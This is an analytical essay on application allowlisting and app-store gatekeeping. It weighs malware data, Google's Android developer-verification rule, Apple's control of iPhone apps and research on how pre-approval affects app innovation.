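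Even a hash rule checks only that a file is the approved one and doesn't control what the file does when it runs. An old version with a known flaw stays on the list until someone removes it, and New Zealand's NCSC warns that attackers also misuse sound programs that organisations permit, including some that come with the operating system. The problem arises because, as Turing pointed out, a program is a kind of data. A spreadsheet program that runs macros can carry out instructions from any document opened in it, but the allowlist checks only the spreadsheet program. Administrators can add narrower rules or forbid particular components, but people may already use those components for their work.

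### Programs that no list contains

A central supplier could spare each organisation much of this work by keeping one list of all the good software in the world. Jonas and colleagues had unusually good data on whether that is possible. Between June 2010 and July 2011, 20.7 million Windows computers ran a Microsoft tool that checked whether they could upgrade to Windows 7 and reported the hashes of their installed programs. The reports covered 36.9 million different files, half of which appeared on only one computer.

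Collecting data from more computers didn't stop new files from appearing. By the fifth week, with about six million computers counted, each new computer was adding an average of 1.6 files that no earlier one had reported, and the average was still about 1.6 at the end of the study. Jonas and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of computers would add another 14 million files. A reference library of some 20 million files kept by NIST, the US standards institute, contained just 0.26% of the files they had found.

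These unique files were concentrated on relatively few machines, and one had 1,528. Even so, 22.5% of the computers had at least one, so an allowlist of every file seen on the other computers in the study would have blocked something on each of those computers. Jonas and colleagues couldn't tell how much the owners would have minded. They thought manual approval might work for a phone's app store with tens of thousands of programs, but not for tens of millions of files.

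However, a rare file can be a copy of a common program. Microsoft, Symantec, Sun and Adobe produced more of the unique files than anyone else, apparently because their installers made slightly different copies for different customers. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) identified further causes in data from 100 million computers that ran Norton security software. Some programs have a licence key written into them, and Microsoft's .NET system compiles programs on the user's machine to suit its processor. A publisher rule can admit a customised copy if the publisher signed it, but a file compiled on the user's machine doesn't carry the publisher's signature.

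Li and colleagues found that about 89% of program files existed on only one machine in 2015, up from 81% in 2012. Among these files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1, so blocking every unique file would block 80 harmless files for each malicious one. They trained a classifier that caught 92% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. If that error rate applied to all the unique files, the classifier would still flag 112 harmless files for every 92 malicious ones, so they first filtered out obviously harmless files.

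The odds look different for programs that people download from the web. In *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci tracked 1.8 million files that customers of the security company Trend Micro downloaded and ran over seven months in 2014. Almost two years later, they still couldn't classify 83% of the files, even after checking two lists of known software and the verdicts of more than 50 antivirus products. About 69% of the computers had run at least one of these unknown files. Among the files they could classify with confidence, malicious files outnumbered harmless ones by about four to one.

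The data behind that ratio exaggerate both the danger and the share of unknown files, so they make refusing unknown downloads look more attractive than it is. The monitoring left out downloads from trusted addresses, such as Microsoft's updates, and stopped reporting a file after 20 downloads, so it covered mostly obscure software. There is also no reason to think that the unclassified files were malicious in the same proportion as the classified ones. An organisation that blocks all unclassified files refuses many programs that nobody knows anything about, which may be worthwhile if its staff rarely need obscure downloads.

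### Letting the user decide

Users know whether they meant to install a program, and a central list doesn't contain that information. Gates, Li and colleagues built CodeShield (2012) around this idea, which they called personalised application whitelisting. Each Windows computer has its own list, and CodeShield blocks foreign code that the user didn't ask for. The user makes the security decisions, instead of an administrator, through a new kind of prompt. Thirty-eight people ran CodeShield on their laptops for six weeks, and Gates and colleagues concluded that the results demonstrated its usability.

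The trial is encouraging because it took place on computers in everyday use, where people would soon have noticed an intolerable number of interruptions. But 38 people would meet few real attacks in six weeks, so the trial is better evidence of how annoying the list is than of how well it protects people. A personal list also depends on its owner, who may add a malicious program after being persuaded that it is a printer driver.

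In *I'm regretting that I hit run*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested how well people tell harmful programs from harmless ones. They gave 36 people a Windows laptop with the antivirus software switched off and sent them six programs, one at a time, through an imitation of Microsoft Teams. Three were obscure but harmless, such as a real printer driver. The other three were ransomware, a hidden cryptocurrency miner and a program that gives an attacker remote control. The participants were split equally between people with no technical background, people with a computing background and security specialists. They could run the programs and search the web before deciding.

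Participants correctly identified 88% of the malware but only 62% of the harmless programs. In a second session, they were also given a simple tool that showed which files each program opened and which countries it contacted. Their scores rose to 94% and 66%, though some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone used the tool second. Specialists did only moderately better than beginners in the first session, answering 81% correctly compared with 68%, and the gap nearly closed in the second.

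People often relied on poor clues. Some distrusted a program because it opened no window, or judged it by its file name. Windows puts a small shield on programs that will ask for administrator rights, and three participants took it as a sign of safety. Prior knowledge could mislead the specialists, who sometimes remembered trouble with a similarly named program and went looking for faults.

The malware score overstates how much protection users would provide. Many participants recognised the ransomware because it had already encrypted the laptop's files, and a real employee would have lost those files by then. The score for harmless programs may be too pessimistic, because participants knew they were looking for malware and half of the programs they received were malicious. Even so, users this cautious would refuse many harmless programs. At the first session's error rates, they would stop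 88 of the 100 harmful programs in the earlier example of 10,000 new programs, but would also refuse about 3,760 harmless ones.

Judging programs also takes time, with the median correct decision taking four minutes. A thousand computers like those in Jonas and colleagues' study would hold roughly 1,600 files not found on any of the millions of computers counted before them. Checking these files at four minutes each would take more than 100 hours, and reviewers would still misjudge over a third of the harmless ones. A managed office would probably have fewer such files, since many of the computers in the study seem to have belonged to consumers.

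### How many organisations manage it

New Zealand's NCSC calls application control one of the most effective defences against malware and ransomware, but gives no figure for the benefit. Uptake is better measured, and the figures suggest that many organisations find application control difficult. It is one of the Essential Eight, a set of security measures from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) reports that 22% of government entities reached Maturity Level 2 across all eight measures. According to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*, the figure was 15% in 2024, and that level has been compulsory for many agencies since July 2022.

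The share of agencies that have reached the required level for application control is at least 22% and could be much higher, because the 22% figure excludes agencies with an excellent allowlist but poor backups. However, Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents* names application control among the areas where agencies particularly lag. Nearly 60% of agencies gave old technology as their main obstacle to the Essential Eight as a whole. ASD is now replacing the scheme with one under which organisations will report area by area, as iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* explained in October 2026. That may eventually give a clearer figure for application control.

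CISA reviewed successful and unsuccessful projects and found that success depended on resources and organisational readiness. It concluded that most allowlisting projects don't last without enough money or the right skills at the right time. University staff in the 2017 discussion *Endpoint Protection* had similar experiences. One college had licences for 300 computers but had only got its product working on about 70. Another participant had fewer than 100 computers, all with the same standard software and users who couldn't install anything. Writing the rules was "pretty easy" and the trial blocked little of value, but the participant said they might abandon the project if it became too much to manage.

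### Which machines lose little and which lose much

Li and colleagues' data help show which computers suit an allowlist. They compared ten million computers that each had at least ten harmless unique files with ten million that had none. A component of Visual Studio, Microsoft's toolkit for writing programs, appeared on 8,511 computers in the first group and one in the second. A Citrix component for running virtual desktops appeared on one computer in the first group and 4,392 in the second. Li and colleagues took software like the Citrix component as a sign that a machine was tightly controlled or had a special purpose.

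A shop till runs the same few programs every day, so its list of approved hashes can stay short, and an unfamiliar program is almost certainly unwanted. Allowlisting may even make the till work better because, as eWeek pointed out, antivirus scans and frequent updates put a heavy load on the ageing computers that many shops use. A control-room computer that runs the same plant software for years is similar, as long as its supplier can say which files belong there.

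Servers usually have a fixed job too, but some constantly create new program files. One of Microsoft's systems for building websites generates at least one for every page that uses .NET code, and can leave thousands of unique files on one machine. A hash list would be unworkable on that machine, although the list for the same organisation's mail server might need few changes between updates.

Ordinary office computers fall in between. In Jonas and colleagues' study, 11% of the fifth of computers with the fewest programs had a unique file, half the overall rate. Smart App Control, a Windows feature, first monitors how someone uses a computer and tries to determine whether its restrictions would suit them, as text/plain's *Cybersecurity Metaphors* describes. A college whose policy appears on Carlpedia, its online guide for staff and students, blocked unapproved programs on selected computers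 in the business office and the IT department, and only logged them on most others.

An approved list hinders developers the most, because their work is making programs that nobody has approved yet. Each time a programmer changes and recompiles a program, the new file has a new hash and no history on any other machine. If programs were approved by hash, the programmer would have to ask permission dozens of times a day. A rule that trusted everything in the programmer's working folder would avoid this, but it would also trust any malware saved there. Researchers who write their own analysis programs or try out little-known tools have the same problem. New Zealand's NCSC suggests considering a sandbox or an isolated device for such users before adding exceptions to the list.

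## Are phones safer when the maker controls which apps run?

A phone maker can keep one approved list for all its customers, which spares them the upkeep that many organisations fail to manage. Apple does this for the iPhone. Every app needs a signature that traces back to Apple, and in most countries ordinary owners can get apps only from Apple's App Store. Google lets owners of Android phones sideload apps, which means installing them from a source other than the device's official store, such as another store or a website.

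iPhones have less malware by every count described below, but none of those counts separates the effect of Apple's control from other differences between the phones. Google is now tightening Android's rules as well, and the statistic it cites in support is hard to interpret.

### What each check can see

*Appendix N* to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's 2022 study of mobile platforms, which drew on outside experts, found the security models of iOS and Android "broadly similar". Both systems keep apps apart from one another and require digital signatures, and both official stores review apps before listing them. The experts thought that attacks through undiscovered software flaws rarely reach average consumers, because these flaws are valuable and attackers save them for important targets. Harmful apps are a greater risk to most people, so it matters what the checks on apps can detect.

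Neither company publishes the details of its review, but the CMA inferred that each probably uses two methods. In static analysis, people or software examine the app's files for problems such as misuse of the phone's functions. In dynamic analysis, they run the app in a test environment and watch what it does. Neither method can catch everything, since no checker can predict what every program will do. For example, an app could behave well in the tests and misbehave only after its maker's server sends a command.

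Reviewers sometimes miss malicious apps. In the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), an uncorrected trial transcript, the malware researcher Wenke Lee mentions several that Apple failed to detect, including Lee's own experimental app, Jekyll. Google has missed some too. Joker, for example, is malware that spends the victim's money by sending text messages, and *Appendix N* cites an estimate that people downloaded apps containing it from Google Play 200,000 times.

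A signature shows that the holder of a specific key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This lets a phone refuse a fake update to a genuine app. Apple issues the certificates for iPhone apps, so it can trace a signature to an enrolled developer. Android has long accepted apps that developers sign with keys they made themselves. These keys link one version of an app to the next without revealing who made them.

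| Check | What it inspects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| App review | The app's files and its behaviour in tests | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger, and scams that use only ordinary functions |
| Signature | Whether the file is exactly what the key's holder signed | What the app does, and who holds a self-made key |
| Identity check | Who the developer is | What the app does, and whether someone bought or borrowed the identity |

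A fake app that charges a subscription for nothing is a scam that uses only ordinary functions. The CMA found that fraudulent copies of real apps had appeared on iPhones, including a copy of the FlickType keyboard.

Android and iOS differ most in which apps must pass review. Google reviews the apps it lists on Google Play, but not necessarily those offered by other stores and websites. Apple reviews nearly everything, but the CMA describes two exceptions. Large organisations can give employees internal apps without review. A Mac owner can also write an app and install it on an iPhone over a cable, but can't easily share it with strangers.

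App review appears to filter out harmful apps reasonably well. The studies the CMA consulted found fewer harmful apps in the more established stores, and one study of apps removed from Apple's store found no malware among them. Review also delays or rejects harmless apps. Developers told the CMA that the rules were opaque and that reviewers seemed to apply them inconsistently. In April 2026 the CMA published commitments from Apple that cover app review (CMA, *Apple's mobile platform*).

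### Google's identity check for Android

In August 2025 Google announced that every app on a certified Android phone would have to come from a developer who had registered with Google (Frey, 2025). Certified phones are, broadly, those that come with Google's own services. Google would confirm who the developer was but wouldn't review the app. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey, a Google vice-president, compared this to the identity check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags.

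Frey argued that criminals hide behind anonymity, so when Google takes down one malicious app, its maker can quickly release another. Frey cited an internal analysis that found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) announced in March that registration was open to all developers and put the figure at over 90 times. Brazil's banking federation and government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand had already welcomed the verification plan.

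Google first intended the rule to cover every app installed in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from 30 September 2026. A note dated 29 September in Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) clarified that the first stage would cover only participating stores. The rule took effect the next day at seven of them. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) lists these as Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and the stores of five other phone makers. These stores will apply the rule worldwide from January 2027. Google will extend it to every other source, including downloads from websites, over the following months, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

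Owners who want an unregistered app can still install it through what Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe describes the steps:

1. The owner turns on developer mode in the phone's settings, which is hard to do by accident.
2. The owner confirms that nobody is coaching them through the process.
3. The owner restarts the phone and unlocks it again. The restart ends any phone call or remote-control session that a scammer might be using.
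4. The owner waits a day, then confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. The owner allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. A warning still appears before each installation, but the owner can tap "Install anyway".

Google designed the steps to counter scams in which a caller claims that the victim's savings or a relative is in danger, then stays on the line while the victim switches off the phone's protections. The day's wait is a minor inconvenience for an enthusiast, because it happens only once, but it gives a frightened person time to calm down or ask someone for advice. A patient scammer could ring back the next day, so the wait will probably stop only some of these scams.

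There are two further exceptions. Developers can install apps from a computer without the waiting period by using Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a standard programming tool. Students and hobbyists can open a free account without government ID and share their apps with up to 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20.

Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, but most installs come from Google Play, where Google registered eligible apps automatically. If Play supplies 87% of installs, as it did in a study by the security company NortonLifeLock, and all of those apps are registered, an unregistered 1% of all installs would be about one in thirteen of those from outside Play. The 99% figure is also a share of installs, so thousands of little-used apps could be unregistered without affecting it much. In June Forsythe said only that registered apps accounted for "a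 large majority" of installs from outside Play.

### The case against the identity check

The open-source app store F-Droid is among the rule's fiercest opponents. Its July 2026 post *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* goes as far as calling Google's verification software a virus. The post's main, more careful argument is that an identity check doesn't stop anyone from distributing malware for the first time. At most it slows down an offender whom Google has already caught, and who can create or buy another account. F-Droid would prefer Google's existing malware scanner to check apps more closely if they request sensitive permissions or come from suspicious sources. It also suggests letting phone owners choose among several independent verifiers.

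F-Droid also has a practical problem because it distributes apps written by volunteers. According to heise's *F-Droid*, it wrote in a 2025 blog post that it could neither register the apps in the volunteers' names nor force the volunteers to register. An app that people still use may therefore end up unregistered if its author has lost interest.

The campaign group Keep Android Open objects to the fee, the identity documents and the contract with Google. Its page *Your phone is about to stop being yours* argues that malware authors can register while dissidents and some independent developers often can't. The page also complains that there is "no opt-out", which overstates the rule, since the same page describes the advanced flow. The group's stronger objection is that this flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without releasing a new version of Android, so Google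 could later make the wait longer or remove the option. Control over registration also gives Google power over developers who never use its store.

Google replies that developers can still distribute apps wherever they like and that the advanced flow and hobbyist accounts address the community's concerns. Frey adds that identity checks on Google Play, which began in 2023, have helped stop criminals who exploited anonymity, but gives no figure for the improvement.

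Lee's testimony gives Google some support, even though Lee appeared for the iPhone owners who were suing Apple. Lee denied that other stores caused Android's malware, and considered Android's failure to identify developers the most important difference between the two systems, since attackers don't want to be identified. F-Droid replies that an attacker can use someone else's identity. Google's identity check may still help if new identities are expensive and Google catches offenders before they recover the cost. Neither side gives the figures needed to work this out.

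In an Android Authority poll that Keverenge cites, 82% of respondents thought the advanced flow was overkill or made Android less open. People who answer polls on an Android news site are more likely than most to sideload, and perhaps less likely to follow a scammer's instructions, so the poll mainly measures annoyance among the people the flow inconveniences. Even before the new rule, the CMA (2025) had heard that Android's warning screens discouraged sideloading. The rule doesn't apply to LineageOS, a project that makes an Android system without Google's services. Holwerda (2026), in *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification*, quotes the project as saying that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers is also convenient for Google.

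### What "90 times more malware" measures

Neither Frey nor Forsythe explains what Google's analysis counted. Forsythe's wording, "over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources", could equally describe the total amount of malware or the likelihood that an app is malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate* restates the claim as a likelihood, with a sideloaded app 90 times as likely to be malware as one from Play.

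It makes a large difference whether the *rate* or the *number* of malicious installs is 90 times higher outside Play. If 900,000 of a million installs came from Play and 9 of those were malicious, a rate 90 times higher would mean 90 malicious installs among the other 100,000, while a number 90 times higher would mean 810. Google may also have counted different malicious files instead of installs. That would raise the ratio if attackers make many slightly altered copies of the same app to escape detection, even if few people install each one.

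The rise from 50 to 90 is just as hard to interpret. Sideloaded malware may have become more common, or Google may have counted more sources, since Forsythe leaves out the word "internet". The ratio would also rise from 50 to 90 if Google removed 44% of the malware on Play and nothing else changed.

The comparison is probably also biased towards Play. Google decides what counts as malware and removes the malware it recognises from its own store. Malicious apps that Google doesn't recognise stay on Play, but they wouldn't be counted as malware. Google can't remove apps from other people's websites, so malware it recognises stays there and is counted.

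The people and apps in the two groups differ too. Sideloaders include enthusiasts who want an open-source calendar, people looking for pirated games, and victims who install whatever a scammer sends them, so an average over all of them is a poor estimate of the enthusiasts' risk. Play's stricter review also causes some of the difference, because criminals who can't get an app past it have to send victims a link instead. If Android blocked all installs from links, some of those criminals would give up, and others would try harder to get into Play or switch to a scam that needs no app.

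NortonLifeLock's study found much smaller ratios, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal transcript, in which Apple's lawyer read out the results. The study looked at unwanted apps, a broader category than malware, and found that they made up 0.6% of installs from Google Play. Other app stores were on average five times riskier, ranging from Amazon's and Vivo's, which were almost as safe as Play, to some that were up to 19 times riskier. Play supplied 67% of unwanted installs because it supplied 87% of all installs. Those two shares imply that installs from all sources outside Play were about 3.3 times as likely to be unwanted as installs from Play.

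Google measured something different at a later date, so the study doesn't refute its figures. Both sets of figures support the claim that Play is safer than the average alternative, but the Norton figures also show that some alternatives are much safer than others. A rule that treats them all alike will add work for developers at stores that already have few bad apps.

Even an exact ratio of sideloaded to Play malware wouldn't show how much malware an identity check prevents. If *r* is the share of malicious installs that come from developers Google has already caught, and *d* is the share of those installs that the check stops, then malicious installs fall by *r* × *d*, assuming the check deters nobody else. With invented values of 30% for *r* and 50% for *d*, they fall by 15%. Frey gave no figure for *r* but reported that the scams in the first four countries often came from repeat offenders,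 which suggests that *r* is fairly high there.

Results from those countries could eventually supply the missing evidence. Pogorelec's account of Google's November update has figures for registrations and installs but none for malware. Early results would be hard to interpret because the first stage covers stores, including Vivo's, whereas Google's warning was about malware sideloaded from the internet. Google also chose countries where these scams were especially common, and scams may decline after an unusually bad year even without a new rule. The best test would compare malicious installs in the four countries with those in similar countries where the rule hasn't started, and would include sideloading from websites once the rule covers it.

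### How much safer iPhones are, and why

At the same trial, Apple's lawyer presented Lee with figures from a 2020 Nokia report, based on networks that used Nokia's security software. Of the infected devices in 2019, 47.15% ran Android and 0.85% were iPhones, a ratio of about 55 to 1. Lee pointed out that there were about twice as many Android devices, which brings the ratio per device down to roughly 28 to 1. Attackers also prefer larger platforms, so a larger platform may attract more than its proportional share of attacks.

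A year later the shares were 26.64% and 1.72%, a ratio of about 15 to 1, or 8 to 1 per device. The gap had shrunk by more than two thirds, although Android allowed other app sources in both years and Apple didn't in either, so openness alone can't explain the gap's size. Nokia blamed apps from outside the official stores for much of Android's problem. Lee accepted Nokia's numbers but not that explanation.

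Apple also makes both the iPhone and its software, so it can send a security fix to all supported phones. On Android, the fix may have to pass through the phone's manufacturer and the network operator, and some manufacturers are slow or stop sending fixes after a few years. *Appendix N* reports that only about 22% of Android devices in the UK ran the latest version of Android in April 2022. By January of that year, 72% of iPhones from the previous four years ran the latest version of iOS. The comparison overstates Apple's lead, because it leaves out older iPhones, and an older version of Android may still receive security fixes. But the CMA thought that Apple's control over the whole product explained at least part of its advantage in system security. Apple would still control both the phone and its software if it allowed other app stores.

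Central control can also delay security fixes. Apple has required iPhone browsers to use WebKit, its own software for displaying web pages, and it delivers WebKit updates with operating system updates. Google can update Chrome on Android through its app store, sometimes more often. The CMA later found that rival browser engines were about as secure as WebKit and that Apple's rule kept browser makers from issuing security updates more often, Computer Weekly reported.

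In October 2025 the tribunal ruled against Apple, holding that its restrictions were neither necessary nor proportionate to the benefits Apple claimed for a centralised system, according to Legal Futures' *Apple users set for damages after first trial win for collective action*. The case was about competition and prices, so the ruling doesn't measure how much malware Apple's review stops. A company's app review can protect people well even if the company doesn't need to be the only reviewer. The CMA had similarly suggested in 2022 that another store's review could in theory be as effective as Apple's, and that Apple could inspect the process.

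### After Europe opened the iPhone

Apple warned in *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* (2021) that allowing sideloading or other stores would "cripple" the iPhone's privacy and security protections. Epic Games, Match Group and FlickType, which all sold apps through Apple's store, told the CMA that the danger was exaggerated. They pointed to the Mac, where people can install software from the web after Apple has scanned it for malware, a process called notarisation. Both sides had money at stake, since Apple typically took a 30% commission on purchases through its store.

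The EU's Digital Markets Act has since forced Apple to allow other app stores, which the regulatory *Glossary of Terms* calls "alternative app marketplaces" and defines as stores permitted on iPhones in the European Economic Area. Apple still notarises the apps they distribute, so the change tests whether other companies can run stores safely while Apple keeps a basic check. Android has gone further by allowing unrestricted sideloading.

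The evidence above can't show whether Apple's forecast was right, because Nokia's figures end in 2020 and *Appendix N* dates from 2022. A count of infected iPhones before and after the opening might not show it either. If the new stores supplied 2% of installs and were five times as risky as Apple's (the average ratio NortonLifeLock found on Android), the overall rate of bad installs would rise by only 8%, which would be easy to miss among ordinary yearly changes. Investigators would need separate rates for each store and a comparison with iPhones in countries where Apple's store is still the only one.

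## Does a gatekeeper reduce what people invent?

A gatekeeper that refuses a harmless app wastes the developer's work, but the larger worry about pre-approval is that some programs never get written. In 2006 Zittrain forecast that buyers worried about security would move to devices "off limits to amateur tinkering". He thought that if this had happened by 1994, many of the internet's later uses would never have developed, because the software behind them couldn't have reached enough people. The iPhone, which runs almost nothing without Apple's approval, has since provided a partial test of that forecast.

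### The iPhone after Zittrain's forecast

Apple kept the iPhone closed to outside programs for a year and twelve days, until it opened the App Store in July 2008. By early 2010, outsiders had written over 100,000 apps and iPhone owners had downloaded them three billion times, according to *Dr. Generative* (Grimmelmann and Ohm, 2010). One app, Nearest Tube, displayed signs to the nearest Underground station over the camera's view of the street. Another, Ocarina, turned the phone into an instrument that people played by blowing into the microphone.

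Grimmelmann and Ohm agree with Zittrain that generativity is valuable, but they argue that restricting it in one place can increase it overall. Zittrain's example of an open machine, the Apple II, came with its circuit board already assembled, while earlier hobby computers came as bags of parts. Buyers gave up some control over the hardware, but many more of them could start writing programs. Likewise, an iPhone with sealed hardware can support inventive apps, and its browser can open websites that Apple never approved. Grimmelmann and Ohm conclude that a system only has to be "generative enough", and that we should judge the devices available to people as a group.

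The comparison with circuit boards fits app review poorly because a fixed board limits all programmers in the same known way, whereas a reviewer decides case by case after the programmer has done the work. Grimmelmann and Ohm partly concede this. They consider approval before release worse for generativity than a maker's power to change a device later, and they describe some odd refusals. Apple rejected an app by Mark Fiore, a Pulitzer-winning political cartoonist, because it ridiculed public figures, then backed away in embarrassment. It also rejected Scratch, which lets children make simple games. Their optimism also relied on competition. In 2010 they listed five well-funded rivals to the iPhone's operating system that a rejected developer could turn to, but only Android is still a major phone system.

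David Post, another law professor, doubted that locked devices would replace open ones. In *The Theory of Generativity*, he argued that 400 million open PCs remain just as generative when 500 million locked TiVos join them on the network. That is true if the number of PCs stays the same and people keep writing programs for them. But a teenager whose only computer is a locked device has fewer ways to start programming, a danger Grimmelmann and Ohm also saw in the iPad.

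Zittrain changed his emphasis in a 2015 essay. He called the App Store a hybrid of the PC and the information appliance, and acknowledged that it allowed "great innovation". He now objected mainly to its "velvet ropes", which let Apple, or any government that regulates Apple, exclude whole categories of programs. He also noted that app stores were becoming the only practical source of new programs on many devices, including PCs. His original example ended up weakening his case because the controlled phone was far from sterile, although its success doesn't show that control had no drawbacks.

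### Why counting apps doesn't settle it

The catalogue of Apple's App Store omits the apps that Apple refused, those that developers abandoned halfway, and those that nobody started because the risk of refusal was too high. Grimmelmann and Ohm cite the blogger John Gruber, who argued in 2010 that Apple's secrecy about its rules was discouraging developers from starting some apps.

A developer's complaint from August 2026 shows how little a count would register. Godier (2026), in *Browsers have standards, the App Store has judgment*, describes spending about four months on an app in a category that already had hundreds, only for Apple to refuse it without testing it. Anyone counting apps in that category would see hundreds and conclude that it was thriving. (Godier's post originally complained about a second refusal too, but Apple explained that its reviewers had never received the corrected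 version, so developers' accounts also need checking.)

Counting apps can also make a gatekeeper look more harmful than it is. Many apps on Google Play have been near-copies of popular ones with advertising trackers added. If Google deletes 100,000 of these copies, the count falls by 100,000, but users may lose nothing new. Researchers therefore need to compare what happened under one set of rules with what would probably have happened under another.

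### What happened when the rules changed

Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, studied 21 handheld computing systems, the forerunners of smartphones, from 1990 to 2004. He separated two policies that people often call "openness": granting outsiders access so that they can build products for the system, and going further by giving up control of the system itself. Granting independent hardware firms more access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times. Giving up control also helped, but its additional effect was about a tenth as large.

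If the same holds for apps, Apple gained most of the available benefit in 2008, when it let outsiders in while keeping control. *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance*, Boudreau's later study of executives' decisions in the same industry, offers similar evidence, because most of the successful owners opened up to outside developers and kept coordinating the whole system. However, Boudreau's estimates are for new devices made by firms, and an amateur with an odd idea for a program may depend much more on not having to ask permission. App review also makes access conditional, so it falls between his two policies.

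Strong control may even encourage developers to help one another. In *Platform governance matters*, Zhang, Li and Tong (2022) studied the 2013 "jailbreak" of iOS 7, a hack that let owners install apps Apple hadn't approved. They compared posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow by iPhone developers and similar Android developers, whom the hack didn't affect. They found that after the jailbreak, iPhone developers posted 7% fewer questions and answers, and the quality of their posts fell by 15%. They argue that the jailbreak let in pirated copies, so developers had less to gain from their own apps and less reason to share what they knew.

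Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing the same phone with and without pre-approval, but it measured forum posts, which are a very indirect measure of invention. A jailbreak also differs from a lawful second store, which could exclude pirated apps. Zhang and colleagues caution that stronger control isn't always better.

A much larger estimate comes from a study of the GDPR, an EU privacy law that raised the cost of making apps when it took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. Using a model of how developers decide to enter the market and how people choose apps, they estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually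 reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

Janßen and colleagues studied the GDPR, which doesn't require anyone to approve an app, but their reasoning also applies to pre-approval because both add to the cost of trying something. Developers build an app if they expect its revenue to exceed its cost, and they are often wrong. Suppose they are considering 1,000 apps, ten of which would be hits, and a new rule makes the 500 that look least promising not worth building. If developers could predict success perfectly, the rule would eliminate no hits. If they could only guess, it would eliminate about five. Janßen and colleagues' results were closer to the second case. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year or so fell by nearly as large a percentage as the number of new apps overall.

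Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had probably removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Play lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, where the GDPR also applied, shrank by only about 3% between the second and third quarters of 2018. The Oxford researchers thought Google's improved review and changes to its search results might also explain why fewer new apps arrived.

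Their reply seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR caused the exits. If they are right, the apps disappeared because a gatekeeper was clearing out its store, and many of them were copies or out of date. The reply is a weaker objection to a survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These are shares of developers, not apps, so they can't confirm the 47.2% figure, but the survey does count developers whose finished apps never appeared in any store.

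Rules that reduce developers' income don't always reduce their efforts. Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask permission before tracking users outside the app, which cuts advertising income when people refuse. Nowak, Janssen and Figge (2025), in *Opt-In to Innovation*, compared apps with and without advertising networks' code, using a language model to pick out updates that added features or content. Such updates became rarer in both groups after Apple announced the rule, but the decline was smaller among the affected apps, and some results showed an increase. Their developers may have worked harder to replace the lost income.

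By contrast, a study by Kircher and Foerderer, which Nowak and colleagues summarise, found that feature updates fell after Google banned targeted advertising in children's games in 2019. The games of young companies that depended on advertising were affected most. An outright ban leaves such a company fewer ways to adapt than a rule requiring consent. Both studies looked at updates to existing apps, so neither measured how many new apps people decided not to make.

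Apple can also discourage developers by competing with them, and its control of the operating system gives it an advantage. In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) studied 22 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple released an app or built-in feature that did the job of existing apps, using similar Google Play apps as the comparison. Leyden found that Apple's entry deterred new competitors, but the effects varied widely and many markets showed no meaningful response. In *platform design can stifle innovation*, Leyden describes a former rule under which an app lost its accumulated star ratings whenever its developer updated it. This discouraged improvements even though the rule didn't block them.

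### Apps that appeared when Europe opened the iPhone

When the EU made Apple allow other app stores, people could see some of the programs Apple had refused. The first alternative store to open widely, AltStore PAL, launched in April 2024 with two apps, a Nintendo emulator and a clipboard manager. Apple had long practically banned both kinds of app, according to heise online's *First alternative app store for iPhones widely available in Europe*. The store's founder, Riley Testut, told MacRumors in *AltStore PAL Alternative App Marketplace Launches on iPhone in EU* (2024) that the store made most sense for small independent apps that "otherwise couldn't exist" under Apple's rules.

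Apple let the emulator, Delta, into the American App Store at about the same time, and it went straight to the top of the charts, according to heise online's *Android sends its regards*. For more than 15 years, the number of emulators in Apple's store had not reflected demand for them. Delta is good evidence that Apple had refused something popular, but much weaker evidence that its rules had prevented an invention, because emulators, like clipboard managers, were already familiar on other computers.

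Europe also offers only a limited test of what happens without a gatekeeper, because Apple still notarises every app. Tsai (2026) reports in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* that, under terms announced in August 2026, Apple will also take 5% of digital sales in apps from outside its store. One critic Tsai quotes objects that developers still need a contract with Apple to reach iPhone owners. Comparing countries may provide a better test. By July 2026, Japan and Brazil also had alternative stores but the United States didn't, according to Shukla (2026) in *iPhone Owners In Brazil Can Now Do Something US Users Still Can't*. Researchers could look for kinds of app that appear first in the countries with more stores, although developers who write for a worldwide market may not build an app they can sell in only a few places.

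### Who should hold the list

Even if two approved lists contain the same programs, it matters who controls them, because that person decides whether to allow the next program. Doctorow objects to appliances because that person isn't the owner. One of his examples is Nintendo's 3DS games console, which checked its built-in software for signs of tampering and disabled itself if it found any. If such a console wrongly rejects a harmless program, its owner can't override the decision.

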